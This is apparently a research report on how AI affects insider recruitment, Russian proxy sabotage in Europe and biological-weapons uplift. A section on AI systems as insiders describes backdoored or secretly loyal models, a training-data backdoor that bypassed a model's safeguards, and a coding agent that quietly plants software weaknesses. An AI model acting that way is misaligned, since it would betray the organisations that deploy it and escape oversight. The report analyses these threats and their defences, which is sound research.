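The AI's advantage was also clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection. It scored higher on reliability too, but that difference could more easily have been chance (p = 0.076). Reliability matters a great deal to a potential insider, who must believe a stranger will pay them, protect their identity and perhaps get them out of the country.

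Installing an app is a tiny favour compared with sabotage. Romance-baiting victims take much larger risks, and some lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they think they are making a good investment with somebody who cares about them. An employee who agrees to damage a reactor knows that it is a crime, could hurt colleagues and may lead to prison. Employers also train staff at sensitive sites to expect suspicious approaches. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one. The researchers attribute this mainly to hindsight, but it suggests that somebody looking for signs of AI might have found them.

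Scam compounds separate building a victim's trust from using it to take their money. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in the compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using AI in their daily work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. When it was time to take the money, the compounds handed the victim to a senior specialist, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. The researchers expect people to keep doing this last part even if AI takes over the rest.

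A scammer can also work with a very low success rate, because almost anyone with money is a possible target. If one person in 10,000 falls for a fraud, a scammer who contacts 100,000 people gets ten victims. At the same success rate, an attacker who needs to recruit one of 50 people at a particular site has only about one chance in 200. If AI made persuasion two and a half times as effective, roughly the ratio in the app test, the scammer would get 15 more victims, while the attacker's chance would rise to one in 80. Each failed approach would still give somebody a chance to report it.

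AI would probably do more to reduce the time recruitment takes. A human recruiter can cultivate only a few people at once, while an AI agent could keep up many friendships for months. This might work on someone who is lonely or wants to please a friend. In Herbig's latest group, friends brought in eight of the 27 recruits, but those friendships had often involved more than exchanging messages. Spying itself also still involved much personal contact, and meetings made up 57 percent of the known methods of passing information since 1990.

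### Finding the right person

AI may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. Several European intelligence services are testing a tool for this, according to *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes*, an October 2026 article in Intelligence Online, a French publication on espionage. The tool uses data from Bauman University in Moscow, which trains Russian military intelligence officers, to identify potential recruits in Russia's services.

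A tool like this could save a lot of research, but the people it identified might still refuse to spy. Suppose a service employs 2,000 people, two of whom would agree. Someone chosen at random would have a one-in-1,000 chance of agreeing. If AI produced a list of 50 people that included one of the two, the chance would rise to one in 50, a twentyfold improvement. The other 49 would still refuse if approached, and about 19 of them would report the approach at the highest reporting rate consistent with MITRE's experiment.

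Better data might shorten the list further. Debts, foreign relatives and complaints about a boss can all leave traces online, and they correspond roughly to the three main motives in Herbig's table. But many loyal people have these too. The difference between them and the few who would betray their employer may be something never written down, or a crisis that hasn't happened yet. Bunn and Sagan describe many insiders who gave no cause for suspicion until long after they were hired.

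Employers can use similar tools to look for insiders, and they have better data about their own staff, but they also face the problem that real threats are rare. If one of an employer's 10,000 staff is a real threat, a system that catches 90 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people will flag about 100 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged will be a real threat. Such a system can help a security team decide where to look, but it would be unfair to punish anyone on that basis, and especially unfair to treat foreign relatives as evidence of disloyalty. Heavy surveillance could also cause the resentment it is supposed to detect.

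Employers might gain more by using AI to bring together existing warnings. In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, supervisors or colleagues had been worried beforehand about 97 percent of the insiders. Nidal Hasan, the US Army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had openly defended suicide bombing for years. But his official evaluations were all positive, and the Army kept detailed personal files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on. AI could easily have compared the two sets of records if the Army had preserved both, but it could not have made his superiors write honest evaluations when they found it easier to pass him on to another base.

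### Doing without an insider

An attacker that can reach its target remotely may not need to recruit anyone. Herbig notes that governments can now steal secrets directly over computer networks, "threatening to make spies obsolete". If AI makes remote intrusion easier, the effect will be clearest for stealing information, because a file copied remotely is as useful as one that a spy carried out of the building.

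Remote intrusion could matter more than any improvement in persuasion. A vetted employee may refuse whatever an AI system says to them, but remote intrusion doesn't require their agreement, so it removes the step at which they could object or report the plan. Hegghammer and Dæhli did not assess infiltration by computer, so the reassuring record they describe doesn't apply to it.

Remote access is a poorer substitute for an insider when the attacker wants to cause physical damage or needs to understand how a particular site works. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, relied on human espionage to learn about the industrial process. A remote attacker may also miss things any employee would know, such as a change in procedure or a machine that is out of use. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and if remote defences improved faster than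 attacks, insiders would become more valuable again.

### AI systems as insiders

Organisations increasingly give AI systems access that they once gave only to trusted employees. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that an attacker could corrupt such a system and use it much like a sleeper agent, a spy who behaves normally until needed. They call this subversion and distinguish it from sabotage that only makes a model perform worse.

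A subverted model might have a systematic political bias, which ordinary testing should reveal fairly easily. It might have a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The most serious form of subversion is a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger.

Basic backdoors are already feasible. In 2025, a security researcher working alone planted text in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. This backdoor was much simpler than a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for an attacker, but might soon acquire them. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so this judgement may already be out of date.

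A subverted model would avoid several difficulties of human recruitment. It has no family or career to lose, and nobody would have to persuade it to turn against its employer. Terrorists rarely plant a member inside a target, partly because a new employee has to pass checks and then wait for access. A popular model may get access to thousands of organisations as soon as they adopt it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that quietly adds weaknesses to software across the American economy. To do this with people, an attacker would have to recruit an insider at each company.

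The attacker would first have to corrupt the model, however, which might require recruiting an insider at the company that develops it. Banerjee and Aarne think corrupted training data is the likelier route, and this may not require an insider. But a loyalty that survives further training, works in unfamiliar situations and stays undetected during testing would be much harder to create than a simple backdoor. Discovery would also set the attacker back far more than the loss of one spy, because everyone who used the model could check for the same problem.

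Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence: securing the systems developers use to build models, checking the training data, testing the finished model, and monitoring its behaviour in use. They consider all four underdeveloped. Monitoring is the most like ordinary insider security, because it limits the damage even if nobody can prove that the model is trustworthy.

Employers can examine an AI system in ways they could never examine an employee. They can run it through thousands of invented situations, record everything it does and study its internal workings. But some familiar precautions will fail if employers treat copies of a model as separate people. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that an attacker has subverted a model. If a second copy has to approve everything the first one does, the chance that both are subverted is still one in 100. With two models whose risks are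 equal and independent, it would be one in 10,000.

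## What do hired saboteurs in Europe show about paid recruits?

Someone who will set fire to a warehouse for money is much easier to recruit than an employee with access to a particular site. Russia has hired many people for this kind of sabotage in Europe since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has weapons, money and large intelligence services, but it has lost many of the trusted people it had in European countries. Its campaign therefore shows how far a capable state can get by paying strangers.

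These saboteurs are proxies, people outside a state's own services who act for that state. Officials and researchers often call the cheap, replaceable ones "disposable agents".

### Why Russia began hiring strangers

Intelligence officers often work abroad under diplomatic cover. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that governments had expelled about 1,000 Russian officials from embassies since the invasion. According to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said the expulsions had reduced Russia's capabilities and forced it to rely on local volunteers and criminals. Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes him as saying that these were not "the actions of a great power with the strategic upper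 hand".

European officials gave the Financial Times a similar account, which The Moscow Times (2026) summarises. After the expulsions, Russia's services turned to criminals, migrants and unemployed people. Former recruiters for Wagner, the Russian mercenary company, did much of the searching. They had previously signed up fighters in poor parts of Russia, and now looked for Europeans who needed money.

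The expulsions probably explain why Russia had to look so far beyond people it knew, but they don't explain the whole campaign. The officials who credit the expulsions work for governments that ordered them, so they have some incentive to believe the policy worked. Russia's use of criminals is also older than the war. In *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025), Dominika Hajdu of GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, says the security services' ties to the underworld became part of the Russian state in the early 2000s. Iran hires criminals in Britain too, which suggests that criminals appeal to states for other reasons, such as making an attack easier to deny.

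### Who takes the work

The most detailed public data come from GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part in them. About 95 percent of the participants had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. Only one case involved operatives of the Russian security services, and nine more involved people with some connection to them.

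Money was the main motive. Some of the perpetrators supported the Russian government, but all except one of these still wanted payment. By contrast, many of the American spies Herbig studied received nothing. About 90 percent of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, so the common picture of a lone "single-use" agent is mostly wrong.

ICCT describes five types of recruit, which overlap:

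| Type | Number, out of 172 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 25 aged 21 or under, 11 of them under 18 | Wanted quick money and often did not know who the client was |
| Settled diaspora | The largest and broadest group | From former Soviet states, often unemployed or in debt |
| Criminals, hooligans and extremists | 44 with a criminal record, 12 hooligans, 10 with far-right links | Already used to crime or violence |
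| Believers | 26 | Supported the Kremlin, and nearly all knew whom they were working for |
| Travellers | About half | Entered the country for the job and left straight afterwards |

The recruiters overcame people's unwillingness with lies as well as money. After one arson attempt failed, they offered a reward in a white supremacist channel and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. Recruiters who hide that the work is for Russia can enlist people who would otherwise refuse.

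Most travellers received only a few hundred euros, while believers often received several thousand. According to ICCT, believers were paid more because they were prepared to carry out more sophisticated attacks. If so, Russia got mainly simple jobs from small payments to strangers and still needed some loyalty for the harder ones.

Personal connections also mattered more than the phrase "recruited online" suggests. Friends brought in many of the young people. Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory often heard from a prewar acquaintance who now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. One German who planned attacks on NATO bases and railways had fought in a pro-Russian militia in eastern Ukraine a decade earlier and was still in touch with his old commander.

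### Why the counts mislead

The researchers add an incident to the dataset only when they can confidently attribute it to Russia. That often happens long after the attack, when an investigation ends or new evidence appears. The February 2026 update added 41 incidents to the 110 in the first report, but only 12 of the 41 took place in the newly covered months. The other 29 were older, including 20 from 2024.

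The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025* presented the same update as evidence of a sharp acceleration, citing 41 new incidents in five months. That is about eight a month, compared with fewer than three in the first report. But if we count incidents by when they happened, the rate fell after July 2025, from 3.2 a month to about 1.7. Neither trend is reliable, because the first counts old attacks as new ones and the second leaves out recent attacks that nobody has solved yet.

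An earlier rise is easier to believe. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* counts 12 Russia-linked acts of arson and serious sabotage in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Investigators had had longer to solve the 2023 cases, so these figures should understate the increase.

Looser definitions produce much larger numbers. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while the ICCT dataset has 15 German incidents in four years. Later that February, The Moscow Times reported a tally of more than 120 incidents in a single year, from broader tracking that also covers airspace violations and satellite navigation jamming.

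Poland has the most incidents in the dataset, with 31, followed by France with 20. ICCT concludes that support for Ukraine matters most in the choice of targets. But RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* notes that NATO's eastern members attribute sabotage to Russia more often and more quickly than many Western European states do. This may account for some of Poland's lead, though it can't explain why France comes second.

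The data on people have a similar gap, since they cover only identified perpetrators. Skilled saboteurs are presumably harder to identify, so the true share of amateurs could be well below 95 percent, particularly in the most serious attacks.

### Cheap recruits and hard targets

Hired saboteurs are cheap and easy to replace, which is a great advantage to the people who run them. "Sabotage is surprisingly cheap", Kinga Redlowska, a researcher at RUSI, says in its *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026). If a recruit goes to prison, the organiser can easily find another, and may be safe in Russia. The paper on sabotage financing that Redlowska co-wrote calls this the "gig-economy era" of Russian sabotage.

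The recruits have done well if measured by the share of planned attacks they carried out. According to Vlasenko, the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report counted 110 attacks, of which the recruits carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. Strom and colleagues found nearly the reverse for terrorist plots against American targets, where the authorities stopped 68 of 86. To match that proportion in Europe, the authorities would need to have foiled about 336 plots alongside the 89 attacks carried out. The ICCT and GLOBSEC researchers think the true number foiled is significantly higher than 21, because intelligence services often keep their successes secret.

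A simpler explanation for the high success rate is that many of the tasks were easy. The dataset includes graffiti, stickers and pigs' heads left outside mosques, as well as arson and explosives. Almost anyone can put up a sticker, so the overall rate is weak evidence of whether hired amateurs can do serious damage.

Paid recruits sometimes fail at harder jobs. In September 2024 a GRU network twice tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that made military goods for Ukraine. The second pair of recruits travelled from Spain but failed to set the equipment alight.

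The failed drone attack at Leipzig/Halle airport, which Germany blamed on Russia, was more ambitious. On 4 August 2026 the drone hit the wing of a Ukrainian cargo plane, but its explosives did not detonate. A bus driver found the drone several hours later. The plane was empty, though it had recently carried ammunition.

Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026) say in *The GRU's dud drone* that they have direct proof that the GRU organised the attack. According to their investigation, an arms dealer with expertise in military drones phoned an acquaintance from the Russian city of Pskov three weeks before the attack. The acquaintance ran a small company that imported tea, coffee and spices, and his Latvian citizenship let him enter the European Union freely.

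If this account is right, one of the world's largest intelligence services gave an important part in a major operation to a small-time importer because he had a useful passport. That fits a shortage of trusted people very well, but it doesn't show that the shortage caused the failure, because experts' devices fail too. The men also hadn't met through an online advert, and the GRU seems to have worked through people who already knew one another.

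### Poland reports a move to professionals

Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reported in May 2026 that Russia was giving up cheap recruits for more professional networks, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*. ABW found that Russia still relied mainly on one-time agents recruited over the internet in 2023, but put more effort into complex cells drawn from organised crime in 2024 and 2025. Russia preferred people who had been soldiers, police officers or Wagner mercenaries, and trained more agents on its own territory.

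The ABW opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as from 1991 to 2023, and reports 62 arrests. These figures cover more than Russian sabotage, since the agency also investigates spying for Belarus and China. A security service has an interest in describing its opponents as formidable, but it can also see evidence that outside researchers can't.

This is compatible with a dataset in which 95 percent of perpetrators had no formal ties to Russian services. A gangster or a former soldier has no formal ties either, so the recruits could become more skilled without changing that figure. ICCT's own account of an attack on a Polish railway in November 2025 fits the ABW's description. One of the three perpetrators reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed explosives attack on a factory in Ukraine.

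Russia would have little reason to pay for training and experience if disposable agents were good enough for everything it wanted to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur's attempt costs €2,000 and a professional's costs €50,000. Against an easy target, amateurs succeed 20 percent of the time and professionals 70 percent, so a success costs €10,000 with amateurs and about €71,000 with professionals. Against a hard target, amateurs succeed 1 percent of the time and professionals 40 percent, so a success costs €200,000 with amateurs and €125,000 with professionals. Amateurs would also need about 100 attempts on average, and the victim would almost certainly guard the target after the first few.

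Other possible reasons for the shift are that police have become better at catching online recruits, or that Russia wants to do more harm than before. The ABW thinks Russian services now accept that people may die. Whatever the reason, Russia has gone back to looking for experienced people it can trust, whom it was short of in the first place.

### Does it matter if the attacks fail?

A failed attack may be nearly as useful to Russia as a successful one. Redlowska argues in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed or low-impact attacks create fear, use up security resources and test how Europe will respond. RUSI's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) likewise describes many small incidents that together raise the cost of supporting Ukraine. At Leipzig, for example, the drone disrupted flights without exploding, according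 to RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport*.

The argument is right that even failed attacks impose costs. An airport has to search for more drones whether or not the first one worked, and a government has to guard many sites when it doesn't know which one is next. If an attempt costs the attacker €2,000 and makes the victim spend €200,000 on security, the attacker gains even if the attempt does no damage.

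But Russia's services act as if they prefer attacks that succeed. After the attempts on the Lithuanian company, they sent somebody to assess the damage. When the arson attempt on the house failed, they offered a reward for another attempt. Moving to professionals would also waste money if only the number of attempts mattered. It seems more likely that Russia wants the physical damage and settles for causing fear and expense when an attack fails.

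Failure can also hurt the attacker. Unexploded devices and arrested recruits give investigators evidence. The attempt at Leipzig led Germany to accuse Russia publicly, and a frightened public may become more hostile to Russia instead of less willing to help Ukraine. Redlowska argues that the attacks burden Europe, but Russia benefits only if that burden changes what European governments do.

### Could AI agents replace the recruits?

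In her October 2026 commentary for RUSI, Datta Fasel presents AI agents that adapt after each failure as the next step beyond disposable recruits. These recruits give Russia flexibility because it can replace those it loses and vary its operations without committing itself to open conflict. AI agents could extend that flexibility to how an operation runs, making a campaign cheaper and more persistent even if defenders kept detecting it.

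Her evidence is a human-directed espionage operation, described by Anthropic, in which agents rebuilt their tools after security software detected them. She finds no evidence that Russia already runs a coordinated campaign this way, but she thinks the conditions for one are emerging.

The comparison between agents and disposable recruits holds in some respects. Both are replaceable, and neither needs to understand the political purpose of the work. An agent also doesn't need a grievance or payment, and nobody can imprison it. But the agents in her example worked on computers. An agent on a server can write messages, translate, search for information and attack other computers, but it can't cross a border, carry a parcel or start a fire.

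Drones make this division less clear because they can carry out the last part of a physical attack without a person present. McCallum called AI-enabled drones a new challenge. But someone still has to obtain the drone and, usually, bring it within range. In the Leipzig case, the importer's Latvian passport was valuable to the GRU because people still had to travel, and better software would not have supplied another person who held one.

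AI agents could still make some recruits unnecessary without doing their jobs. If Russia mainly wants to harm Europe, it may not care whether the harm comes from a fire or a computer failure. McCallum's examples of Russian attacks included the Leipzig drone and a cyberattack on Polish energy infrastructure. If AI agents made digital attacks cheaper, Russia might therefore hire fewer arsonists. Digital attacks would only partly replace arson, because their damage can be easier to reverse. Ukraine recovered within hours from several of the cyberattacks that Maschmeyer studied. Fires also usually frighten people more than computer failures do.

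AI could also manage human recruits. Finding them, answering their questions and giving them instructions is mostly online work, and it takes up the time of people like the former Wagner recruiters. Suppose one organiser can handle ten recruits, each with a 20 percent chance of completing a job and a 30 percent chance of arrest. On average, this produces two attacks and three arrests. If AI let the organiser handle 100 recruits, the averages would be 20 attacks and 30 arrests. A state that doesn't care about its recruits might accept those arrests, but investigators would have 30 people to question and would find it much easier to see what the cases had in common.

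Better advice from AI might also raise the recruits' success rate. McCallum warned that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable with AI if governments did not limit it effectively. Providing this advice could cost a state less than training professionals, at least for jobs where recruits lack knowledge more than they lack practice or nerve. It would help less with recruits who take the money and disappear, or who change their minds on the way.

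The evidence that anyone has automated the recruiting itself is weak. In November 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence claimed that more than 20 million disguised job adverts had appeared on the chat platform Discord since the start of the year, according to 24 Канал's *Россия вербует агентов в Европе через Discord* (2026). Posting that many adverts would require software, but the software would not need to use AI. Ukraine is also at war with Russia and has good reason to publicise the threat.

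Novinky's *Ukrajinská rozvědka rekrutovala mladé Rusy přes seznamovacího chatbota, tvrdí FSB* (2026) reports that Russia's security service, the FSB, similarly accuses Ukrainian intelligence of using a dating chatbot on the messaging service Telegram to recruit young Russians for sabotage and spying. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't establish that an AI model persuaded anyone, because many Telegram chatbots are simple scripted programs.

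Russia has recruited saboteurs on a large scale in Ukraine. Moldova Suverană's *ADOLESCENȚI UCRAINENI RECRUTAȚI DE SPIONII RUȘI PRIN TELEGRAM ȘI JOCURI ONLINE* cites Ukraine's security service as saying that 365 teenagers made up 26.4 percent of the people Russia recruited for sabotage in Ukraine between 2024 and 2026. That implies about 1,380 recruits in all, eight times as many as ICCT has identified in the rest of Europe over a longer period. If the figures are roughly right, a shortage of recruiters does not explain the lower number in the rest of Europe. Russia may have wanted fewer attacks there, or many of its recruits may remain unidentified.

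Recruiting strangers also gives the police an opportunity, because an undercover officer can answer a public advert, with or without AI's help. ICCT and GLOBSEC recommend closer monitoring of online platforms, particularly Telegram, and more cooperation with private companies. Investigators can also trace a network through its payments, but Redlowska points out that money crosses borders quickly while legal cooperation between countries is slow. AI could help investigators trace payments sooner, though they would still have to wait for another country's authorities to act.

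## Can advice from AI replace hands-on skill?

Advice helps people who lack information, but some skills come only with practice, and people who have them often can't explain what they do. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but can't fully teach that in a recipe. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), he argued that science advances through traditions, learned practices and unstated standards as well as through explicit methods.

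### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They defined explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy impersonally. Tacit knowledge, in the definition quoted in Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb*, is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter for AI because a model might supply advice that nobody has bothered to write down, but it can't supply knowledge that is impossible to put into words.

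In their summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated the work. The physicists expected that producing the nuclear material would be difficult but that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had not foreseen.

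If a weapon depends on skills like these, the world could partly lose the ability to make it. The documents would survive, but once the last experienced designers died, their successors would have to rediscover much of what those designers knew. But several states have built nuclear weapons with little outside help, so a lack of tacit knowledge is better seen as a delay than a permanent obstacle.

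The delay can be long. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, cites 1990s research in which American weapons scientists said that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist took five to ten years. A state can wait that long, but a secret cell with even a 2 percent monthly risk of exposure would have only about a 30 percent chance (0.98⁶⁰) of going undetected for five years.

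### Why expensive weapons programmes disappointed

Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked on the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argues that such programmes rarely achieved as much as their budgets would suggest. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years, and its most ambitious work never got beyond an exploratory stage. The American programme cost about $700 million over 27 years and produced only a small arsenal.

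Ouagrham-Gormley attributes failures in biological weapons programs more to poor management, weak teamwork and the difficulty of passing on skill than to shortages of materials or information. The clearest evidence comes from weapons that Soviet scientists designed at one institute and the authorities then sent elsewhere for production. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published by the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes two such cases. The receiving staff had detailed instructions and samples but could not make either weapon until the original designers came to help.

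In one of these cases, production took five years. The visiting designers filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the work to the new site still took three years of testing, and the result differed from the original weapon. This happened inside one state, with the full cooperation of the people who had the skill.

Ouagrham-Gormley finds such skill in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have personal knowledge, some of it so habitual that they don't know they have it. A team develops communal knowledge, which no member has in full and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation has routines and ways of reasoning that affect whether its work succeeds. Since no single person has all of this, hiring one expert may achieve much less than a leader expects.

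Secrecy makes each of these problems worse. Managers divide the work so that nobody knows too much, which separates people who could teach one another. Teams can't openly ask outsiders for help or compare results. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the threat of an inspection or police raid has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and possibly destroy records. The security measures discussed earlier therefore limit how fast a group learns as well as how many people it can recruit.

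Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in the Hear This Idea interview that the leading civilian researchers who first staffed one new Soviet facility took about five years to become proficient, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American veterans, who had started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

She also asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do the same work. At first, they typically said it would be easy. When she had them go through it stage by stage, they kept adding things the terrorists would have to know, and one Russian scientist concluded that it wasn't so simple. Experts often forget how much they had to learn, so their first answers may exaggerate the danger. But their later answers may exaggerate the difficulty, because people who are asked to list difficulties will list many, and veterans may enjoy describing how hard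 their old job was.

A better reason for caution is that these programmes had the demanding goal of making reliable weapons that an army could store and use on command. A group that cared much less about reliability might need less skill. The programmes also did most of their work before modern biotechnology, and all of it before AI could give useful advice.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

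Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether a rich non-state group could do better. The cult had property, businesses, laboratories and members with university training in science and medicine. It spent about six years and $10 million trying to make biological weapons and, according to *Barriers to Bioweapons*, failed at every stage.

Trained scientists can fail in this way because a degree doesn't give them experience with a particular weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that groups that abandon one biological weapon for another often expect the new one to be easier, but have to relearn much of the work. She also cites Aum as an example of a programme disrupted by fear of the authorities.

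The cult's structure probably made learning even harder. Members regarded their leader, Shoko Asahara, as a spiritual master and had good reason not to bring him bad news. Ordinary laboratories improve partly because junior staff can report failed experiments. An AI assistant might have told Aum's scientists that something was wrong, but one of them would still have had to tell Asahara.

But organisation can't be the whole explanation. The same secretive leaders made the sarin for the Tokyo subway attack. Their chemical programme also had serious problems, but it succeeded well enough to cause mass casualties. The difference suggests that poor organisation does most damage when the work is unpredictable, as with living organisms. It also means that Aum's case gives little reassurance about attacks that need less of this kind of skill.

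### The case against the barrier

In their RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard creates a false sense of security. They see tacit knowledge as a collection of separate abilities, and think AI models can put much of what matters about them into words. They tested three 2024 models in conversation and judged that the models could already guide a motivated user towards making a biological weapon.

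Brent and McKelvey's historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no scientific training, but built a bomb by teaching himself from online sources and working through problems as they arose. Brent and McKelvey believe this work was more complex than much laboratory biology.

Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can learn difficult technical work alone. It is weaker evidence about biology, because chemicals behave more predictably than living things. We also can't infer from one success how many people tried and failed. If persistence and the internet were enough, the barrier was already lower than many people thought, but because Breivik didn't use AI, his case can't show how much further AI lowers it.

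Ouagrham-Gormley, who doesn't name Brent and McKelvey, says this argument defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that an expert could write down. Instructions from AI, however good, are still explicit information, so they don't give the reader manual skill or a team that works well together. A novice also can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

Part of the dispute is over the definition of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey define knowledge as tacit only until somebody can articulate it, so by their definition every improvement in AI advice shrinks the tacit part. Ouagrham-Gormley could accept that and still say that the remaining part is necessary. The two sides also disagree about how much remains, which a definition can't settle.

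They also consider different kinds of attacker. Ouagrham-Gormley studies programmes that employed many people for years, where coordination was bound to matter, whereas Brent and McKelvey start from one determined man working alone. Her evidence comes from real attempts to make weapons, while their evidence on AI comes from conversations in which nobody had to carry out the instructions. Those conversations are good evidence that useful advice exists, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use it.

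Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, which works to reduce biological risks, make a more precise case against the barrier in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They place laboratory skills on a spectrum, from basic manual techniques that people can learn within weeks to the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real obstacle, but argue that some dangerous work may not require it.

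This is a useful correction because it separates the skills a particular harm needs from hands-on skill in general, instead of treating all skills as one barrier. It also raises a question about motive. Jia and colleagues point out that American universities award about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year. If so many people have the basic skills and almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack, then either basic skills aren't enough or, as with simpler attacks, hardly anyone who could try wants to.

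### From written plans to the laboratory

The earliest controlled studies of AI help tested planning on paper. In 2024, RAND found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 expert biologists and 50 students and found small improvements that could have been due to chance. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

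Newer models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices could have gotten more out of them.

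The best public evidence about hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to the internet, and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well. Over eight weeks, participants worked independently on a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

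Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This is no evidence that AI helped, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in the other group, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in AI's favour about one time in seven.

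Hong and colleagues therefore combined results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. AI probably gave a modest benefit of uncertain size, far smaller than the fourfold gain on a computer.

Running such a careful trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

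Incorrect information, rather than a lack of tacit knowledge, probably explains part of the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and records for SecureBio and RAND, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

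AI advice now contains fewer errors, which weakens Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't spot them. But it doesn't address her other point, that correct instructions don't confer skill. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who received bad advice might have failed later anyway. We would learn more from a new trial with current models than from further analysis of the old one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology experiment as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also says that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But that finding comes from internal studies, which outsiders can't check as easily as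 a published trial, and "can succeed" doesn't show how much more often they succeed than people without AI.

Developers have had to decide on safeguards before this evidence was complete. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That was sensible, because a trial that fails to find a large effect is a poor reason to remove a safeguard when the next model may be much more capable.

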